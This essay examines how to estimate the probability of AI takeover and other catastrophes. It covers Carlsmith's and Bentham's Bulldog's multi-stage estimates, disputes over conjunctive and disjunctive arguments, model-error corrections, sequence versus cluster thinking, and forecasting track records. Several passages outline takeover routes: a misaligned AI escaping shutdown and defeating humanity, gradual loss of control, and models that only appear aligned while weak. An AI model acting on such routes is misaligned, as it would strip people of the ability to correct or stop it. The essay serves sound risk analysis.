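Soares's main objection was that humanity needs many things to go right to survive, so disaster doesn't require six things to go wrong. On this view, the case for disaster is a *disjunctive argument*, one whose conclusion follows if any one of several routes holds. Each extra route makes disaster more likely. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity would need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these gives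 a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

This 22.5 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe is inconsistent with Carlsmith's 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, because the two should add up to 100 per cent. At least one list must be treating an optional step as required. Carlsmith had tried to test his estimate by restating it as an argument for survival, but Soares noticed that in this version people survived if any one premise of the original argument failed. The restatement therefore repeated the original calculation and could not have given a different result.

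Carlsmith made a good case in his replies, which Soares published with the comments, that the survival list is the faulty one. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Carlsmith also doubted that his premises left out anything like half of the risk. He wrote that some predictions do require several unlikely events, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, and that the skill lies in finding how many separate uncertainties an argument contains.

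Carlsmith was more receptive to the idea that his steps were too loosely connected. Soares expected few AIs to be able to do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and Carlsmith was already thinking of raising the probability of his fifth premise for a similar reason. Raising it from 40 to 80 per cent would double his overall estimate to about 10 per cent.

A pessimist can inflate a disjunctive argument by adding dangers as easily as a sceptic can lengthen a list of hurdles. Ten unrelated dangers with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Most real cases mix the two forms. In the example on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds by itself. If the first two have a 20 per cent chance of holding together, and the third is unrelated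 to them and has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of disaster is 28 per cent.

### A five-stage estimate of 2.6 per cent

The same dispute returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent. The estimate has five stages:

- People build superintelligent agents (90 per cent).
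- Roughly the present training methods fail to align them (30 per cent).
- More sophisticated methods fail too (30 per cent).
- People don't catch a dangerous AI in time and shut it down (40 per cent).
- The AI is able to defeat humanity (80 per cent).

Bentham's Bulldog thought even this risk was insanely high and wanted the world to do far more about it. The alignment researcher Max Harms agreed on this, but in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* he accused the blogger of all the errors Yudkowsky had listed.

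Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, writing in the review that each estimate already assumed the earlier stages had gone badly. The blogger also argued that AI differs from the Trump case because a candidate who survives three stages will probably survive the rest, whereas people might still defeat a misaligned AI that had given no warning. The blogger added that forgetting to multiply probabilities is a common error too.

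Harms answered that calling the estimates conditional doesn't make them so. The review had also defended its numbers by taking "the outside view on each step", but general caution isn't a good guide to one step deep in a particular chain, as an example from Harms shows. An estimate of 99 per cent for humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in 2093, given survival until then, might feel modest. Applied to every year for a century, it implies a 63 per cent chance of extinction.

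The third stage seems the most open to this criticism. If present methods had failed, alignment would probably be harder than optimists now expect, so a 70 per cent chance that better methods succeed looks too high. Lowering that chance to 40 per cent, and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60 to 40 per cent, raises the total to 7.8 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that a visible failure would also make people more careful.

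Harms listed several routes that the five stages leave out, including a single hostile AI among many friendly ones, a gradual loss of control through competition, and a person using an obedient AI to commit mass murder. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate estimate of 8 per cent, about three times the main estimate of 2.6 per cent, so the main estimate doesn't cover the total risk from AI.

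The low number also depends on people staying vigilant, so it is not a reason to relax. If nobody shut down a dangerous AI, the remaining figures would give 6.5 per cent.

Part of the argument was a misunderstanding. The review called present methods "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide an AI's training). Harms took the term literally and objected that developers might hardly use RLHF for superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed out that the blogger meant current methods in general, and Harms checked and corrected the essay.

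Harms has shown that 2.6 per cent could easily be several times too low, but not that the true figure is close to 100. Nor can we infer this from the number of stages, because five stages give 90 per cent only if they average 98 per cent, and each of those estimates needs its own support. Harms says the central disagreement is about today's AI. Bentham's Bulldog thinks models like Claude are already aligned, while Harms thinks they look friendly only because they are too weak to do serious harm.

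### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a chain with sensible estimates may rest on a bad theory or contain a slip in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. The full risk is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. The model has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 per cent. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more detailed model that gave one in a billion, but was just as likely to be flawed, would leave the total almost unchanged.

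A 1 per cent chance that an argument is flawed isn't a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

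Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist at a conference on global risks who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A court can learn very little from such a number, because the chance that somebody made a mistake is much larger.

This correction matters much less for estimates like Carlsmith's. If the argument behind a 5 per cent estimate has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20 per cent in that case, the corrected estimate is 6.5 per cent. The correction matters more for people who are nearly certain of disaster. With the same assumptions, someone who is 99 per cent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone should lower their estimate to about 91 per cent.

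Longer arguments have more places for a flaw. If every step has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, six steps have an 11 per cent chance of containing at least one, and twenty steps have a 33 per cent chance. However, readers can find a mistake in a written step, which they can't do with a hunch, so spelling out steps makes an argument more reliable only if somebody checks them.

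A second, independent argument can help more than extra detail. If two unrelated models both estimate a risk of one in a million and each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in ten thousand. If the risk is 1 per cent when both are flawed, the total risk falls to about two in a million.

### Checking a chain of steps

Most of these errors leave traces that a reader can look for:

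1. Estimate the outcome before reading a story about it. If the estimate rises afterwards, name the route that the story revealed. If there isn't one, the rise probably comes from vividness.
2. Cross out each step in turn and ask whether the conclusion could still come true. If it could, add the probability of getting there without that step.
3. Before estimating a later step, write down the likeliest reason why the earlier ones happened. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, for instance, the reason may be that it improved too quickly for anyone to respond, and this would make the next failure likelier as well.
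4. Ask someone who hasn't seen the answer to repeat the estimate with half as many steps. A large gap means that the number of steps is influencing the result.
5. Build a separate chain for the opposite outcome. The two probabilities should add up to 100 per cent.
6. Move every estimate by the same modest amount. Taking ten points off each of Carlsmith's premises gives 1.6 per cent, and adding ten, up to a maximum of 100, gives 12.7 per cent. If both results would lead to the same decision, there is no need to argue about the exact figure. Otherwise, start with the least likely steps, because ten more points raise the total by a quarter at a 40 per cent step but only by an eighth at an 80 per cent one.
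7. If the final answer is below 1 per cent or above 99, estimate the chance that the whole argument is flawed and what the risk would be in that case.

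## What should we believe when a general rule and a model disagree?

A step-by-step model can pass every check and still contradict experience, expert opinion or a long trend. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of handling this conflict in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). In *sequence thinking*, a person builds one model of the world, puts a best guess into each part, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In *cluster thinking*, a person draws conclusions from several separate views, such as a model, a track record and expert opinion, and weighs those conclusions against one another. They also limit the influence of an uncertain view, however large the effect it predicts.

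### Vaccines or space colonies

Karnofsky imagined a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to improve the odds that people will eventually settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates how much good each does per dollar and then marks the estimates down. They halve the vaccine charity's estimate twice, once for optimistic evidence and once for possible incompetence. They cut the space charity's estimate by 95 per cent for being speculative, then by 75 per cent for possible incompetence, then by 80 per cent because experts prefer the vaccine charity, and then by another 95 per cent because charities like the vaccine one have a better record.

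That leaves a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second. The space charity still has the higher estimate if it started more than 2,000 times as high as the other, which can easily happen if the donor counts everyone who might one day live on other planets.

A cluster thinker looking at the same facts gives the calculation in favour of the space charity only a little weight, because it could easily be badly wrong. This donor is much surer of the vaccine charity's evidence, organisation, expert support and track record, and so chooses the vaccine charity. Adding another trillion future people to the calculation would hardly affect this choice.

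Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions, partly because one bad guess can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson had based a case for cryonics on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the result would be worthless. Discounting the answer for possible mistakes may not help, because the same fallible person has to estimate the discount. A drunk person who has concluded that jumping from a height is a good idea needs a firm limit on what they will do because of such an argument, rather than a calculation of how much to discount it for drunkenness.

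But Karnofsky also thought the world needed more sequence thinking. It produces ideas that conventional wisdom would reject, and a deep understanding of causes lets people make predictions in situations unlike any they have seen. He preferred to use sequence thinking to explore a subject and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

### Can the limit exclude something important?

Rob Wiblin objected in the comments that the limit could keep a huge discovery from affecting a donor's choice. Suppose a donor believes the solar system is all there is, and already gives the space charity full marks for its possible impact. If astronomers then find that the universe is 10²² times larger, the charity can't get more than full marks, so the donor's choice stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails in the cases that matter most.

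Suppose a government hears 100 warnings of disaster and could prevent each disaster for $1 million. Only one warning is true, and that disaster would cost $1 billion. A government that ignores them all is right 99 times out of 100, but loses ten times as much as one that acts on them all.

Karnofsky replied that the limit should depend on how uncertain the argument is. A moderately certain argument can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and only an extremely uncertain one should have little effect no matter what it predicts. This answers much of the objection, but people who disagree about AI takeover also disagree about how uncertain the arguments for it are.

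The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that if a model with enormous stakes has even a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected stakes are enormous, almost regardless of what other models imply. David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that anyone can invent an opposite scenario with equally high stakes, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone, so high stakes can't replace evidence. Small probabilities also shrink quickly when an argument relies on several of them. If a conclusion needs three unrelated claims with a 1 per cent chance each, its probability is one in a million.

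Chappell answered that people start with different ideas of what is far-fetched, and that neither side can treat its own as the default. That is fair, but Thorstad is right that even a 1 per cent estimate needs support. Carlsmith gives an argument for each premise in his estimate of AI takeover risk, so the estimate deserves more attention than the case of the dictator called Carol, even if some of those arguments are wrong.

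A model can also leave out effects that a rule allows for. Suppose a campaigner thinks that requiring AI companies to report accidents is useless unless regulators can also shut systems down, and that regulators will never get this power. In this model, accident reports have no value. But they could help insurers set premiums and help other companies avoid the same mistake. Someone relying on the rule that industries learn from reported accidents would have kept the proposal without thinking of either benefit.

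Helen Toner, another commenter, pointed out that cluster thinking can look a lot like rationalisation, because someone who loses one argument can always produce another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook each for the other.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, suggested treating a large disagreement between models as a reason to re-examine them. If a general rule implies a 2 per cent chance of harm, a model implies 40 per cent, and both seem equally trustworthy, then the average, 21 per cent, is a sensible figure for a decision that can't wait. But one is probably badly wrong, so the mistake is worth looking for. With ransomware income, the mistake was to overlook the share of victims who paid.

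### Why simple rules can beat complex models

A rule that ignores most of the available information sometimes predicts better than a model that uses all of it. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes 20 comparisons on tasks such as guessing which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, uses past cases to calculate how much weight to give each clue. Tallying gives every clue the same weight and counts how many favour each answer. Regression matched the past cases better, but tallying predicted new ones better on average.

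The explanation is *overfitting*, which happens when a model fits chance features of its data as well as the real pattern. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through almost any ten measurements, including any that are wrong, and its predictions will reproduce those errors. A rule with no adjustable numbers can't overfit, though it may miss a real pattern.

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. Google's engineers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries. After the model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, they expanded it to about 160 variables, and it then gave estimates that were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and a colleague compared Google's estimates with a very simple rule, that this week's share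 will be the same as last week's. Over more than eight years, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38.

Google's model associated flu with winter, but swine flu spread in summer. News reports may also have led healthy people to search for flu. The simple rule didn't use seasons or searches, so it adjusted to each change a week later.

This result counts against complexity more than against causal models. Google Flu Trends found searches that had risen and fallen with flu, but didn't model why people made them. A model that distinguished searches by sick people from searches by curious ones might have done better. The simple rule also works only for forecasts a week ahead, and can't estimate how a new vaccine would affect flu cases.

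Simple rules can lose their advantage when there are more data. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed one of the 20 comparisons, about house prices. A rule that relied on the single best clue beat regression when both had 20 past cases to learn from, but regression won when they had 100. They also built models that used all the information but adjusted their weights only partway towards the values that best fit the data. The best of these models beat both tallying and regression in all 20 data sets, so giving uncertain information less weight worked better than ignoring it.

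These results don't clearly favour simple rules for serious AI harms, even though such harms have few precedents. In these tests, the new cases came from the same source as the old ones, but there are no past AI takeovers to learn from. Models of takeover or biological attack also have a different problem from overfitting. People guess most of the inputs instead of fitting them to data, and a modeller who can adjust thirty guesses can reach almost any answer.

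### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

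| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

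The first two forecasts are Todd's own, and most people's were lower. The third came from superforecasters, and the last is the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024.

Todd's explanation of his early mistakes shows the risk of compromising between two predictions. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older, slower trend. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, so they underestimated progress when the faster trend continued.

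Some forecasts were close, and some were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was close on most tests, including FrontierMath, where people expected 40 per cent and AI scored 40.7. The exception was Cybench, the hacking test used in the cyberattack models, where the median was 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

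An earlier tournament that covered more subjects shows that "experts underestimate new technology" is a poor general rule. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 questions that 169 experts and superforecasters answered in 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard. But both groups greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, whereas the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

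Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, which supports Karnofsky's preference for combining views, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that the trend would continue.

### What do these records show about risk?

A track record on AI capabilities is relevant to the steps in a risk model that depend on capabilities. Someone who thought AI takeover was unlikely because AI wouldn't match top mathematicians until the 2050s should now think it more likely. Someone who thought it was unlikely because people would notice a dangerous AI and shut it down has much less reason to change their mind.

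Forecasters can underestimate what AI will do in tests and still overestimate its effect on the world. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, far fewer novices with AI succeeded than forecasters expected. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The NCSC's forecasts of cyberattacks were also fairly accurate, although they concerned gradual changes in a common crime.

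In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on 38 near-term questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Some of those questions concerned biological and nuclear weapons, but many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, and anyone who always predicts "no change" does well on those. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another at 1 per cent, ten years without a catastrophe favour the first by odds of only about 1.09 to 1.

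Forecasts of smaller or more immediate harms are easier to score. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, and State of AI Report will grade that prediction in 2027. One result won't show much about a forecaster's skill, but the results of a few dozen such forecasts could.

### When more modelling can't change the decision

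People can sometimes act without settling a disagreement between a rule and a model. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and fully prevents a harm of 10. For someone who wants to keep average losses low, it is worth buying if the chance of the harm is above 10 per cent. Suppose also that a general rule gives a chance of 20 per cent, a model gives 60 per cent, and every other reasonable estimate lies in between. The safeguard then prevents an average loss of 2 to 6, which is more than it costs. More modelling might bring the two estimates together, but it couldn't change the decision to buy the safeguard.

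If reasonable estimates run from 5 to 60 per cent, learning more could change the decision, because at 5 per cent the average loss is only 0.5, less than the safeguard's cost of 1. The *value of information* is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if one learned something before making it. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 5 or 60 per cent. Someone who knew which it was would pay 1 for the safeguard at 60 per cent and accept an average loss of 0.5 at 5 per cent, for an overall average of 0.75. Buying the safeguard now costs 1, so finding out first is worth up to 0.25.

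An unreliable study may be worth nothing. If a study is right 80 per cent of the time and points to the lower figure, the chance of harm is still 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60, or 16 per cent. This is above 10 per cent, so the buyer should get the safeguard whatever the study finds. The study could change the decision only if it were right more than 91 per cent of the time.

All of this depends on the range of reasonable estimates being wide enough, and people tend to make their ranges too narrow. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people to answer questions about AI progress with ranges they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer. Their ranges for how well AI would do in a programming contest were so narrow and so far apart that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. A decision-maker can allow for this by asking how wrong the estimates would have to be to change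 the decision. In the first example, the safeguard would be worth its price unless the true chance was less than half the lowest estimate.

The safeguard may also work less well than hoped. If it prevents only 30 per cent of the harm, it is worth buying only when the chance of harm is above 33 per cent. That threshold falls between the rule's estimate of 20 per cent and the model's estimate of 60 per cent, so the decision again depends on which estimate is right. But testing the safeguard may be easier than finding that out.
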